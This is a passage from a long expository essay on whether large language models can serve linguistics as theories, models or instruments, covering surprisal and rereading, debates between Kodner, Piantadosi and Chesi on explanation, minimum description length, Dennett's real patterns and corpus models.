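| Rate of looking back | +92% | +8% | +102% | +21% |
| Time on the word and on rereading, when people looked back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

The models did well when people kept reading forward, but they predicted almost none of the rereading. No plausible surprisal value could account for the shortfall. Even at a generous estimate of 12.4 milliseconds per bit, a delay of 584 milliseconds would require a difference of 47 bits, and the model behind that estimate gave no word in the test sentences more than 25 bits.

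Larger models and longer training made the predictions worse, as in ordinary reading. But the small models failed too, and so did networks trained on explicit sentence structures and models with deliberately limited memories. Timkey and colleagues doubt that using inner layers would eliminate the errors. Commercial training can't be the main cause, because all these models failed. They more likely failed because rereading involves something besides prediction, such as noticing a mistake and repairing it.

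Linguists learned about this limit on what surprisal can explain by using language models. Some psycholinguists had proposed that a word's predictability accounts for all of the difficulty in such sentences. Timkey and colleagues gave them good reason to reject that proposal, and could not have tested it nearly as well without models to supply the probabilities. The broadest version of the objection therefore fails, because even models that process text differently from people have helped settle a question about how people read.

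The objection to the largest models is partly right. Their final probabilities are a poor guide to how long people look at words in ordinary text, and they learn from too much text to be a good guide to what a child could learn. But they predict the N400 better than small models do, and their inner layers may predict reading times just as well. Linguists therefore have to choose a model that suits their question, which often won't be the newest and most capable one.

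The effects of tuning alone are a fairly weak reason to avoid chat products, since tuning slightly worsens the match to reading times in some models but improves the match to brain scans. The stronger reason is that chat products do not offer earlier layers, earlier checkpoints or smaller models from the same family, all of which a linguist can try when a large open model gives "Tupelo" too high a probability.

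## Prediction and explanation

A linguist who has found the model that best predicts reading times may still not know why people read as they do. Kodner and colleagues raise this objection against language models in general. Even if a charity trained a model, published everything about it, and found that it predicted what people say and which sentences they accept, they would deny that it explained much. For them, a theory is an understanding of a mechanism, and nobody understands how such a model arrives at its predictions.

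### Epicycles and three bodies

Kodner and colleagues draw their first analogy from astronomy. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe and had each planet move on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved along a larger circle. In their account, astronomers added epicycles to epicycles until the system fitted the observations better than Copernicus's Sun-centred theory did when it first appeared. Copernicus was nevertheless closer to the truth, and later versions of his theory were much simpler. Kodner and colleagues doubt that astronomers would have arrived at the Sun-centred theory if everyone had assumed the right theory was already somewhere inside Ptolemy's model.

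Epicycles could fit the planets' motions because enough circles of the right sizes and speeds can reproduce almost any repeating path. A good fit was therefore weak evidence that the circles were real. Chomsky has made a similar complaint about language models, comparing them to a physical theory that consists of the words "Anything goes". Piantadosi answers that flexible models differ. A network with three layers can in principle compute anything computable, but it would be bad at predicting text, and some earlier designs also did worse than transformers. Researchers can therefore compare designs to learn which assumptions matter, but they first learn which assumptions help a machine predict text, and these may or may not be what gives English its grammar.

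The Ptolemy analogy is weak because his system was intelligible, and a trained astronomer could say which circles accounted for the position of Mars. Its explanation was clear but false, whereas the complaint about language models is that nobody can get a clear explanation out of them. Ptolemy's system is a good warning against trusting a theory because it predicts well, but it doesn't show that an opaque model must be wrong.

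The second analogy is closer. Newton's law gives the pull between any two bodies, but physicists have no usable general formula for the paths of three bodies that all attract one another. Kodner and colleagues cite promising work in which neural networks predict these paths. Although the networks help with this problem, nobody proposes to replace mechanics with them.

They were answering an example of Piantadosi's, in which a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist can write one equation that contains both possibilities:

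F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If α is 1, the force falls off with distance. If α is 0, it falls off with distance squared. At a distance of 2, the first law gives a force of 1/2 and the second a force of 1/4, so a few measurements will settle the value of α. Piantadosi concludes that fitting a parameter can be a way of choosing between theories, and that training a language model does the same thing with billions of parameters. The result may be hard to read. The equation could also be written like this:

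F = (α × (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

It gives exactly the same forces, but few people could look at it and say what α = 0 means.

Kodner and colleagues reply that the physicist had both hypotheses, and knew what they meant, before fitting anything, and used the fitting only to choose between them. They seem right about the example, since a few lines of algebra turn the second equation back into the first, and nobody has the equivalent algebra for GPT-3. But the three-body analogy also depends on having an agreed theory. Physicists all accept Newton's law as the theory behind the motion of three bodies (at ordinary speeds), while linguists disagree about the theory behind language. The analogy therefore shows that a successful network needn't displace a good theory, but not that generative linguistics is a good theory.

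### What explains "she walks"

Kodner and colleagues give an example of the kind of explanation they want. English speakers say "I say she walks" but not "*I say she walk" (linguists put an asterisk before an ungrammatical sentence). The sentence contains one clause inside another:

[I say [she walks]]

In Minimalism, the verb receives a copy of its subject's features, such as person and number, and the copying works only between items that are close together in the structure. In "I say she walks", the subject of the inner clause is "she", so the verb there takes the third-person singular form "walks". "I" comes first in the sentence but belongs to the outer clause. A rule that made every verb agree with the first noun or pronoun would produce "*I say she walk".

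Structure, features and closeness also explain why "I think she loves herself" is fine and "*I think she loves myself" is not. A word like "myself" has to refer back to the closest eligible noun or pronoun in the structure, which here is "she". Linguists who accept these ideas because they explain verbs therefore already have most of what they need to explain this quite different pattern.

The account also makes a prediction about languages that nobody has described yet. If agreement follows structure, no language should have verbs that agree with whichever noun comes third. In an English that worked this way, "The keys to the cabinet in the hall" would be followed by "is", because "hall" is the third noun, and the verb in "She walks" would have nothing to agree with. *Simplicity and the form of grammars* (Chomsky 2021) gives a deeper reason to expect this, arguing that the core of syntax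 builds structures without any linear order, and that words get an order only when speakers turn the structures into speech. A rule that applies before the words have an order cannot pick out the third noun.

A model trained on English might choose "walks" every time and still give nobody a reason to expect anything about other languages. The linguists' account does give such reasons, which is a real advantage. However, Kodner and colleagues add that linguists update the theory when they discover new kinds of agreement. Every science revises its theories, but a revision may only accommodate the latest observation, as when astronomers kept adding epicycles. The prediction about the third noun is valuable because it rules something out in advance. A theory that gained a new clause for each newly described language would explain much less.

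### Piantadosi on "why" questions

Chomsky complains that language models cannot answer "Why this? Why not that?" One of Piantadosi's replies is that Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold instead of others, and they are still deep science. Anyone who keeps asking "why" does eventually reach an assumption, but Newton's laws still explain the tides and the orbits of the planets. A linguist who asks why verbs ignore the third noun wants that kind of explanation, and nobody can read one in a model's list of parameters.

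Another reply depends on how language evolved. Our ancestors may already have had a brain system for predicting sequences, which language later took over. If that system was anything like a language model, its strengths and weaknesses could explain why languages have the form they do. Piantadosi grants that if the system and language evolved together, the system might not explain the form of language. So models could help answer some "why" questions, but only in combination with evidence about human evolution and human brains, which has to come from other sources.

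Generative linguists also ask why children never say things like "The dog is believed is hungry". Piantadosi says language models suggest that the best theory of the sentences a learner hears doesn't allow this one. That may well explain how a learner comes to reject the sentence, but it takes for granted that the sentences people say have a certain pattern, and Kodner and colleagues want to explain that pattern. An English-speaking child can learn from examples that verbs agree with their subjects, but those examples don't explain why no language makes verbs agree with the third noun in a sentence.

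Piantadosi also questions Chomsky's own explanation of why only humans have language. Chomsky bases it on Merge, the operation that joins two items into a set, and justifies Merge by calling it the simplest possible operation. Piantadosi asks what makes it simpler than other basic systems, such as a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, or even the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters. Chomsky argues that the language faculty should have a simple form because it emerged suddenly, citing evidence that it appeared at about the same time as modern humans and hasn't changed since. Even if he is right about the date, this is a reason to expect something simple, but it doesn't show that Merge is the simplest candidate.

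Piantadosi doubts that generative linguists have found any true universals to explain, and prefers other explanations of why languages are as they are. For instance, languages tend to keep related words close together, perhaps because this makes sentences easier to process. These explanations may be better than Chomsky's, but people stated them in words and tested them on many languages, without having to extract them from the parameters of a trained network.

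### Language as a complex system

In a 2012 interview, Chomsky imagined replacing the physics department with a huge computer that analyses endless video of what is happening outside the window. He said the computer would predict what happens next better than physicists ever could, but it wouldn't give the kind of understanding that science aims at.

Piantadosi thinks this overlooks systems that people can study only by simulating them. Even if all stock-market traders followed a rule as simple as "maximize profits", it would be hard to predict the market from that rule. Honeybees following their own individual rules somehow decide together when to swarm. A researcher can simulate individuals following a set of rules and see whether the collective behaviour appears. If it doesn't, some principle is missing. Language may be a system of this kind. Piantadosi observes that no "single core nugget"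 like Merge accounts for the models' success, so there may be no short theory of grammar to find. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) also argues for embracing complexity in psychological explanations.

Kodner and colleagues think the stock market is a terrible example for a science to follow, because financial firms spend enormous sums to keep their predictions up to date and secret from competitors. They prefer the example of the bees. But researchers who model a colony also write explicit mathematical models of what each bee does, and nobody has anything comparable for the parts of a large language model.

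This difference makes the bee simulation explanatory. If the simulated bees swarm, the researcher can point to the rule responsible, remove it and check that the swarming stops. Engineers write a language model's architecture and training objective, but not its grammar. The model may therefore help explain how a grammar could arise from those ingredients, but somebody still has to describe the grammar that arose.

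A complicated system can also have a simple description at a higher level. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet a one-line law relates its pressure to its temperature and volume. Piantadosi himself notes that physicists understand systems at several levels. The billions of parameters in a network, or neurons in a brain, are therefore little evidence against the existence of a short theory of grammatical agreement.

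### Two small grammars

If both sides claim to offer more insight, it would help to have a way of measuring it. Chesi complains that generative linguists often invoke "genuine explanation" without giving any measurable criteria. His test case is the pair of tiny grammars from Chomsky that came up earlier:

- G1: X → Y W B, and X → Y W
- G2: X → B W Y, and X → Y W

The arrow means "can consist of". If X is a verb phrase such as "read the book", G1 lets a speaker add "in the library" at the end, while G2 also allows "in the library the book read". Each grammar contains seven symbols. Brackets for optional items shorten G1 to four symbols, X → Y W (B), but they don't shorten G2.

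Chesi presents this as a correction of Chomsky, and reads him as wanting to show that size should not matter. But Chomsky also counts four symbols for the shortened grammar and uses that number to measure its simplicity. He rejects counting the symbols before applying the right notation. The two disagree about where the notation comes from. Chesi holds that G1 is compressible because both of its rules begin with Y W, a repetition that a general method of compression can exploit. Chomsky holds that universal grammar supplies the brackets but nothing similar for G2, and he calls this "an empirical assumption about language".

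Chomsky has the stronger argument here. Suppose someone invents a notation in which X → Y W [B] means "either Y W, or B followed by W Y". G2 now has four symbols too. Linguists would find this notation absurd, but only because they know that languages don't tend to work that way. One could add a penalty for defining a strange notation, but its size would depend on the language used to write the definition. Katzir, O'Donnell and Rasin (2021), who introduced the journal issue containing Chomsky's article, note that simplicity is always relative to a frame of reference. Piantadosi makes the same point against Merge, so there is unusual agreement that a symbol count depends on the notation.

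### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, or MDL, extends this kind of counting from grammars to grammars plus data. Imagine sending someone a collection of sentences in code. You first send a grammar, and then use the grammar to abbreviate the sentences. The best grammar is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

total length = length of the grammar + length of the sentences when encoded with it

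A grammar that lists every sentence is too long. One that allows any string of words is short, but it rules nothing out, so the sentences take many bits to encode.

In a made-up example, the data are verb phrases of the two kinds that G1 allows, and 55% of them include B. Each symbol in a grammar takes 3 bits. With either version of G1, each phrase takes 1 bit, to record whether B is present. A third grammar uses another 7 bits to state that B occurs 55% of the time, which reduces the average length of an encoded phrase to about 0.993 bits because the choice is slightly predictable. The last grammar allows any string of Y, W and B, so the sender has to spell out every phrase, using 6 bits for Y W and 8 bits for Y W B.

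| Grammar | Length of grammar | Total for 100 phrases | Total for 1,000,000 phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y W (B) | 12 bits | 112 bits | 1,000,012 bits |
| Y W B or Y W | 21 bits | 121 bits | 1,000,021 bits |
| Y W B or Y W, with B 55% of the time | 28 bits | 127 bits | 992,802 bits |
| Any string of Y, W and B | 12 bits | 722 bits | 7,100,012 bits |

With 100 phrases, the compact grammar scores best, and the "anything goes" grammar scores very badly even though it is just as short. Results like this make MDL attractive. MDL fits Chesi's definition of descriptive adequacy, which is covering more data with fewer instructions, and he later claims that it subsumes "genuine explanation" in a form that linguists can measure.

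Graf (2025), in *The dose makes the poison*, objects that the answer depends on the choice of data and on how one encodes it. One of his main worries is that with a large corpus, the simplicity of the grammar, which syntacticians care about, barely affects the result. In the last column of the table, with a million phrases, a clumsier grammar that happens to include a statistic about libraries wins by more than 7,000 bits, despite the compact grammar's 9-bit advantage. Graf also quotes Marina Ermolaeva, who used MDL to compare Minimalist analyses and warned that very small datasets can favour grammars that overfit, meaning that they capture accidents of the sample. He concludes that MDL is an elaborate modelling task full of arbitrary decisions, and asks how linguists should decide which comparison to trust.

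The objection doesn't apply to every comparison. The first two grammars in the table treat the data the same way, so they are 9 bits apart however many phrases there are. Fit outweighs length only when two grammars fit the data differently, but most real rivals in syntax probably do.

Chesi prefers a few well-chosen contrasts to a bigger corpus, partly in reply to this objection. He adds that linguists need compression that discards irrelevant details, such as the exact wording of each sentence. In the example, this would mean keeping one phrase of each kind and ignoring how often each occurs. The totals for the first three grammars then become 14, 23 and about 30 bits, and the compact grammar again has the lowest total.

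This preserves the result only because the linguist decided beforehand that the frequency of "in the library" has nothing to do with grammar. Chomsky would agree with that decision, but Piantadosi, who thinks probability is central to language, might not. Once linguists have agreed on a notation and on which data count, they can use MDL to hold themselves to their assumptions, which would be useful in a field where Chesi finds so much inconsistency. They can't use it to settle disagreements about those assumptions.

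Graf would prefer to count what speakers have to remember. In a language where the vowels "a" and "o" can't occur in the same word as "i", "baboba" is a possible word and "babobi" is not. Someone who checks each sound against the sounds just before it has to remember the last two, because a consonant comes between the vowels, but someone who ignores consonants has to remember only the last vowel. Graf and other linguists apply the same idea to sentences by keeping a separate record for each kind of relation between distant words. An analysis that needs fewer records requires less memory. This measure also has a frame of reference, but the frame is a claim about human memory, which psychologists could in principle test.

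For language models, the result depends heavily on the method of counting. As Piantadosi points out, making a text more probable is the same as giving it a shorter description, so training a model reduces the second part of the total, the length of the encoded text. The first part, the model itself, is enormous. Chesi puts GPT-3 at about 350 gigabytes, which is more than nine bits for each of the 300 billion tokens it was trained on, before any of the text is encoded. By comparison, a program that derives "Alice scolds Bill" needs less than 300 bytes, though it has only three words and puts no restrictions on how they combine.

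But the sender doesn't have to send GPT-3's parameters. The sender and receiver could start with identical untrained networks and train them in the same way as the text arrives. The message would then need only the training program, which is short, and the encoded text. Counted this way, a language model might do very well. Chesi accepts that the computational approach may be ahead in descriptive adequacy as he defines it, unless linguists can set aside a large amount of data as irrelevant. By his measure, the best theory of English could therefore be a system that no linguist understands.

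### Whether a theory has to be intelligible

Many linguists would refuse to call such a system a theory, however short its description. Chesi attributes this view to three replies to his target article: those by Jason Ginsburg, Onea and colleagues, and Rizzi (2025), whose reply is titled *On the complementarity of Generative Grammar and Large Language Models*. Rizzi also distinguishes the two enterprises by their goals, since generative grammar aims to explain a natural object, the human language faculty, while language models belong to a technological programme.

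Chesi's position is mixed. *Large Language Models Under Evaluation* (Chesi 2025) reports tests of GPT-4 and other models on Italian. GPT-4 captured some constraints on where a speaker may not insert an extra pronoun, similar to the "it" in "*the book that I read it". A child arguably could not learn these constraints just from hearing correct sentences. Yet Chesi describes the "theory" in GPT models as "not linguistically intelligible in any relevant sense". He closes by suggesting that linguists adjust what they expect from intelligibility and ask for consistent, measurable theories. He argues that the demand for intelligibility has already narrowed several times since Galileo, and that a system can be unintelligible at one level and simple at another. For example, connectionists, who pioneered the use of neural networks as models of the mind, found simplicity in the individual units and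 connections, while minimalists look for it in Merge.

There is a practical reason to keep demanding that theories be intelligible. Someone who understands the agreement rule can work out what it implies for a new construction, or for a language nobody has recorded, and then check. With only the model, they would have to run it, and a model of English can't be run on an unrecorded language. Being able to work out a theory's implications is more than a pleasant feeling of understanding. It doesn't make the theory true, as Ptolemy's shows, but it makes the theory's mistakes easier to find.

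The demand that an explanation follow every step could also be too strong. Nobody can follow every step by which billions of neurons produce a sentence, so by that standard linguists could not explain how people speak or write either.

### Real patterns

Some AI researchers accept roughly that conclusion. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on a network that recognises pedestrians. Hinton said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. They also quote Hendrycks and Hiscott, who wrote in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp.

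Futrell and Mahowald think this is too pessimistic. Their main evidence is that linguists have found short descriptions that capture a good deal about how people judge new sentences and how much languages vary. The same descriptions have also helped researchers study language models. Futrell and Mahowald relied on concepts such as case marking and the relation between a question word and the gap it leaves later in the sentence in their own experiments on models. They say that anyone who wants to understand language, in a brain or in a model, will have to use such concepts or reinvent them.

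Hinton's argument is good evidence that no short set of rules gets every case right, but much weaker evidence against a short description that gets most cases right and helps people understand the rest. For example, the rule that verbs agree with their subjects doesn't predict exactly what people will say, because a speaker who loses track of a sentence may say "The key to the cabinets are missing". But without the rule it would be hard even to identify this as an error.

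Futrell and Mahowald borrow the idea of "real patterns" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to describe the status of such rules. Their favourite example is beliefs. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, including many who have never thought about it, so there is probably nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to this belief. Talking about beliefs is still an excellent way to predict what people will do. A pattern can therefore be real, and can explain something, without matching any single mechanism. They think the rules and structures of linguistic theory are probably real in this way, both in people and in language models.

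The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman suggested in their commentary that this gets Dennett's idea backwards. A standard example of a real pattern comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, producing complicated shapes that travel across the grid. The complexity there emerges from a simple lower level, whereas linguistic theory is supposed to be a tidy account of a messy one. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs and desires are also real patterns, and that what underlies them is notoriously complicated. This reply seems sufficient, since Dennett's idea doesn't require the lower level to be simple.

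A linguist who accepts the idea of real patterns can agree with Kodner and colleagues that the explanation of "she walks" lies in subjects, features and structure, and still learn from a network that has no neat component for any of them. But the concept of a subject, like the concept of belief, has to be justified by its usefulness for prediction. If someone found other concepts that better predicted people's judgements and the range of human languages, and that were as easy to reason with, linguists would have good reason to switch. Futrell and Mahowald don't think language models have produced such concepts, and they still regard linguistic theory as the best available account of what speakers know.

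## Theory, model or instrument

If linguistic theory is still the best account of what speakers know, linguists need another reason to be interested in language models, and theoretical linguists were slow to find one. In *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, Baroni (2021) went through 514 works that cited a 2016 paper on verb agreement in neural networks. Only six came from theoretical linguistics, three of them opinion pieces, while four came from computational studies of agriculture. Baroni attributes the neglect to how unclear it is what experiments on networks mean for theories of language.

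The question is hard partly because a network could serve a linguist as a theory, a model or an instrument. A theory has to imply that some things can happen and others can't, and give a reason to expect this. A model has to resemble something else closely enough, in some respect, that people can learn about that thing by studying the model. An instrument has to take measurements or carry out a task reliably enough to help answer a question. In astronomy, Newton's laws are a theory, an orrery (a clockwork solar system) is a model, and a telescope is an instrument. An orrery can show how eclipses happen even though gears don't drive the real planets.

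One thing can serve as more than one of these. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Modelling Language* that physicists have rejected Niels Bohr's theory of the atom but still find it useful as a model, because it is simple and fairly accurate about some phenomena. A language model could likewise be a bad theory but a good model, or a bad model but a good instrument.

### Networks as theories

Piantadosi thinks that language models already qualify as theories, because they are precise enough to run on a computer, which shows that they are internally consistent, and because researchers can compare their predictions with people's judgements and brain activity. When Piantadosi wrote, a variant of GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a standard collection of grammar tests. This was the highest score of any system, and supporters of minimalist grammars did not seem to have tested those grammars on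 it.

These are advantages over a theory that exists only as a series of articles. But a program can run and score well without amounting to a claim about language, so someone still has to say which part of the program is the theory.

Baroni argues that an untrained architecture defines a space of possible grammars. Once trained on English, the network is one of those grammars, because it takes a string of words and predicts whether an idealised speaker would accept it. Chesi compares a trained network to an adult's grammar and the architecture to the Language Acquisition Device, Chomsky's name for whatever allows a child to reach that grammar.

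This distinction partly answers the previous section's complaint that a model of English gives no reason to expect every language to lack a rule making verbs agree with the third noun. An English speaker's grammar doesn't give one either. Predictions about other languages would have to come from the architecture, for instance if transformers turned out to be bad at learning such a rule.

The architecture can't be the whole theory, though. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment in which networks learned to turn statements into questions using a rule based on word order. A later study used the same data with a different training objective, and its models learned a rule based on sentence structure. So a theory of learning would have to specify at least the architecture and the training procedure.

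Architectures do differ a great deal in what they learn from the same examples. Baroni describes an experiment by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, who trained networks on just four pairs of inputs and outputs and then tested them on longer strings:

| Input | Output in training | If the rule is "take the middle letter" | If the rule is "take the third letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| aabaa | b | b | b |
| bbabb | a | a | a |
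| aaaaa | a | a | a |
| bbbbb | b | b | b |
| aaabaaa | (test) | b | a |

The third letter of a five-letter string is also its middle letter, so the training examples fit both rules. Transformers were strongly biased towards the middle letter, which Baroni treats as the hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time, had the same bias when given an attention mechanism, which lets a network draw directly on any part of the input. Without attention, LSTMs were strongly biased towards the third letter, as were convolutional networks, which scan the input through a small moving window. Since the data fit both rules equally well, these biases must have come from the networks.

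This result is awkward for Piantadosi, who cites Baroni's view that networks are theories but also calls their architecture "relatively unconstrained". Kodner and colleagues point out that Baroni's claim has another half, which is that networks are not blank slates. The two halves belong together. An architecture is a theory only to the extent that it favours some grammars over others, and the more it does so, the less its success shows that a learner can manage without built-in preferences. (Those preferences might still have nothing to do with language in particular.)

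#### Can a network learn anything at all?

Some linguists object that neural networks can't be theories because they exclude nothing. Chesi attributes this objection to Joe Collins, to Onea and colleagues, and to Ramchand. It starts from a theorem that a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Roughly, if one unit switches on when its input passes 2 and another when it passes 3, subtracting the second unit's output from the first leaves a bump between 2 and 3. With enough bumps of the right heights, a network can trace any continuous curve as closely as anyone likes. Someone who says only that the mind is some neural network has therefore said almost nothing about which languages are possible.

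Chesi calls this a risky argument for a generative linguist, because it also applies to the rewriting rules that generative linguistics began with. A rule such as X → Y W replaces a single symbol. If rules may replace any string of symbols with any other, they can generate every language that a computer could list, including one with third-noun agreement. Much of Chomsky's early work went into finding restrictions that would leave a grammar with just enough power.

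Linguists now broadly agree that describing human language takes slightly more than rules that replace one symbol at a time. Such rules can generate all the mirror-image strings, like "abba", but they can't generate exactly the strings with two identical halves, like "abab". Some Swiss German clauses follow the second pattern, with the objects in the same order as the verbs they go with.

Chesi's reply shows that the objection proves too much, but it isn't a complete defence, because linguists did go on to restrict their grammars. A defender of networks has to do the same. There has been some progress, and Chesi cites evidence that networks with a recurrent memory are better suited to unlimited nesting than transformers. The theorem also concerns what networks could compute with enough size and the right parameters, not what a particular network will learn from a particular text. Kharitonov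 and Chaabouni's networks had very clear learning biases, whatever they could have computed in principle, and once GPT-2's parameters are fixed, it computes only one function.

One part of the objection still holds, because nobody can simply deduce an architecture's restrictions from its design. A linguist can deduce from a rule about structure that third-noun agreement should not occur, but someone has to train a transformer to find out what the architecture implies about it.

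#### Theories that nobody defends

Baroni would like linguists to treat networks as theories but sees two obstacles. One is that researchers aren't committed to any particular architecture. At a 2018 workshop on the analysis of language networks, 12 of the 13 papers on linguistic abilities studied LSTMs. Two years later, all nine such papers studied transformers, and only two included LSTMs for comparison. None of the nine gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Transformers had become the best tool for applications such as translation. Baroni finds them less plausible than LSTMs as an account of how people process language, because they take in huge stretches of text in parallel.

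The engineers' goals do affect the science here, because if the theory under test changes whenever a better translation system comes out, nobody is really testing a theory. But the fault lies in how linguists and computer scientists choose their networks. They could correct it by choosing an architecture for a linguistic reason and keeping it long enough to find out where it fails.

The other obstacle is that researchers mostly check whether networks have learned patterns that linguists already know. A good theory should also predict patterns that nobody has looked for, as syntacticians do when they predict which adjective orders other languages should allow. Baroni thinks getting such predictions from networks would require a better understanding of how they work.

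Opponents also argue that a trained network would be a theory of the wrong thing, because it learns from what people write, while generative linguists want to explain competence. Grindrod reports the philosopher Gabe Dupre's version of this argument. People say "Had lunch at Franky's earlier", with no subject, but a grammar of English that allowed this might have to be much more complicated, so some linguists treat it as a learned exception. Nothing in a network's training marks such sentences as exceptions. Competence also covers sentences far too long for anyone to say, which no corpus contains.

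The gap between competence and performance is a good reason not to equate GPT-2's probabilities with a speaker's grammar. But it doesn't follow that performance reveals nothing about competence, since children also have only other people's performance to learn from. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, add that if corpora contained no relevant patterns, most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant along with language models. They lean towards the view that the models can contribute to linguistic theory but are not theories themselves. That seems right for now, though an architecture together with a training procedure could be a theory of how people learn language. Somebody would have to propose it as one, say what it rules out and defend it.

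### A model of what?

A model has to be a model of something, even if it leaves its mechanism unexplained. Veres (2022), in *A Précis of Language Models are not Models of Language*, argues that large networks merely extrapolate from the text they were trained on. In a longer paper, discussed by Grindrod and by Ladyman and Nefdt, Veres proposes calling them "corpus models" instead of language models.

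Veres's argument relies on computer programs, because the grammar of a programming language is completely known. OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model trained on public code, solved up to 60% of a set of programming problems, but more than 90% of its answers were grammatical. One problem was to test whether a number is prime. A wrong answer returned "true" unless the number was divisible by a smaller number from 2 upwards. The program was grammatical Python, but it classified 1 as prime.

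If Codex learned the grammar of Python, Veres says, we learn nothing new about Python from it. If it imitates Python without having learned its rules, then a network's success with English is no evidence that English lacks rules, because the same kind of network succeeds with Python, which certainly has them.

The second point is a good reply to anyone who thinks that fluent chatbots have refuted grammar. The first is less convincing for English. People wrote the rules of Python, so nobody needs a network to discover them. But linguists disagree about how much of English grammar a learner can pick up from examples, and Veres concedes that it would be theoretically interesting if a network could learn rules without instruction.

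#### More than the training text

Grindrod objects to the corpus-model view on the grounds that a perfect model of a corpus would be able to recite it, and engineers try to prevent this. They penalise large parameters during training, which discourages the network from fitting every chance detail of the text. They also judge models by how well they do tasks with new material. For example, Google's BERT learned both to fill in missing words and to tell whether one sentence followed another. Other researchers found that dropping the second exercise improved results on several tests of language comprehension, so they left it out of a successor called RoBERTa, which was meant to be good with English in general rather than just with its training text.

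Grindrod also points out that companies later train models on other material, including people's ratings of the models' answers. This shows that a finished chat product models more than its original corpus, but the addition may be the company's idea of a helpful answer, which isn't part of English. Base models give better evidence of modelling more than the corpus, because they do well on sentences that weren't in it. As Ladyman and Nefdt say, a corpus is a sample of everything people write and say, and a model that predicts text from outside its corpus is to that extent a model of the larger whole. It also inherits any biases in the sample.

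#### Language as a public object

Grindrod proposes that this larger whole is a language in the everyday sense, such as English, which exists in a community and not just in one person's head. Chomsky calls this E-language (for "external") and contrasts it with I-language, the internal system that generative linguists study. Chomsky considers E-languages unfit for science because their boundaries are arbitrary. Speakers of some German dialects, for example, can't understand some other German dialects, even though their own are very close to dialects of Dutch. He also thinks E-languages explain nothing, since a complete account of each speaker's I-language would already explain which sentences are well formed.

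Grindrod answers that economists can study wages in the north of England even though the north's boundary is rather arbitrary. Explaining one speaker's grammar also wouldn't by itself explain how people communicate or how languages change. Drawing on the philosopher Carlos Santana, Grindrod accepts that linguists can reasonably study language as a mental system, as a social object and even as an abstract one.

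A public language is largely a set of conventions. Groups sustain conventions by following them, so the best evidence for them is a record of what many people have said or written. Language models learn from such a record. They also learn much else, such as where Elvis Presley was born, but Grindrod's argument requires only that they learn the conventions too.

This proposal turns the models' need for huge amounts of text from a weakness into an advantage. A network that needs 15 trillion words is a poor model of a child, because no child hears that many, but a community of millions of people produces that much language quite quickly. Dupre's missing subjects are no longer a problem either, because leaving out the subject in a casual message is one of the conventions of English.

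A drawback of the proposal is that a model of public English isn't automatically evidence about universal grammar or how children learn language. It also matters whose English the model represents. Web text contains little ordinary conversation and mixes many communities, so a company that selects text for its own reasons also selects which communities the model represents. A linguist who wanted a model of English as spoken in Glasgow would need different data.

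#### Who decides what a model represents

Nobody at OpenAI built GPT-2 to represent the conventions of English. Ladyman and Nefdt report the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a model represents something only when an agent uses it for a purpose. They don't adopt this view, but they take care to keep their argument compatible with it.

If van Fraassen is right, the purpose doesn't have to be the maker's. A teacher can use a grapefruit as a model of the Sun, even though the farmer grew it only to sell. By the same reasoning, a linguist can use a company's network as a model of English, even if the company built it for profit. The teacher's purpose doesn't make the grapefruit a good model, though. It can show the Sun's size relative to an Earth about a millimetre across, but it doesn't help explain sunlight.

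Grindrod borrows a way of making such purposes explicit from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who calls the modeller's decisions a "construal". A linguist who used GPT-2 to study agreement might make these:

| Part of the construal | What the linguist decides | Possible decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | What each part of the model stands for | The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" stands for how likely speakers are to use "are" there |
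| Scope | Which features of the language the model covers | Agreement in written English, but not pronunciation |
| Dynamical fidelity | How closely the model's output has to match | Within ten percentage points of what speakers do |
| Representational fidelity | Whether the model has to produce its output in the same way | No, or only that it must keep track of the subject |

These decisions are harder for a language model than for a few equations, because nobody knows in advance what the model's parameters do. Grindrod expects linguists to develop a construal gradually as they learn more about the networks, and admits this will take a lot of work.

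They also need evidence that the model gets its results from the features that matter. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn from a network without following its calculations, as long as they have good evidence connecting it to the thing they want to understand. Sullivan's example is a network that recognises skin cancer from photographs of moles, since doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Kodner and colleagues use skin cancer as a warning, because some promising networks turned out to be responding to the rulers and ink marks that doctors had left in the photographs. Knowing that a mole's appearance is related to cancer doesn't show that a network is using that appearance. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that some philosophers therefore ask for some understanding of the network as well.

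A network can also pass a linguistic test by using a shortcut. Kodner and colleagues inspected the agreement sentences in BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs, and found that the subject is right next to the verb in two-thirds of them. In the rest, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", another noun comes between them. But the correct verb always agrees with the leftmost noun, so a network that followed only that rule would get every pair right. It would fail on a sentence like "The senators' niece hasn't arrived", because the leftmost noun is plural and the subject is singular.

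#### How good a model has to be

Ladyman and Nefdt think critics often ask more of language models than scientists ask of other models. A Newtonian model of Mercury represents the planet as a point, leaves out its magnetic field and how gravity acts across space, and gets the orbit slightly wrong. It is still a good model for many purposes. Scientists can also use several models of one system for different purposes, and any model may have features that don't represent anything in the system.

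Ladyman and Nefdt then grade language models by what they are models of. The models are good models of their training text. They are decent models of learning in a limited sense, because they help to map what a learner could do under conditions unlike a child's. Ladyman and Nefdt are cautiously optimistic that the models also capture some of the "modal structure" of language itself, roughly what is possible in a language and what would follow if something were different, though not necessarily the mechanisms in people's heads.

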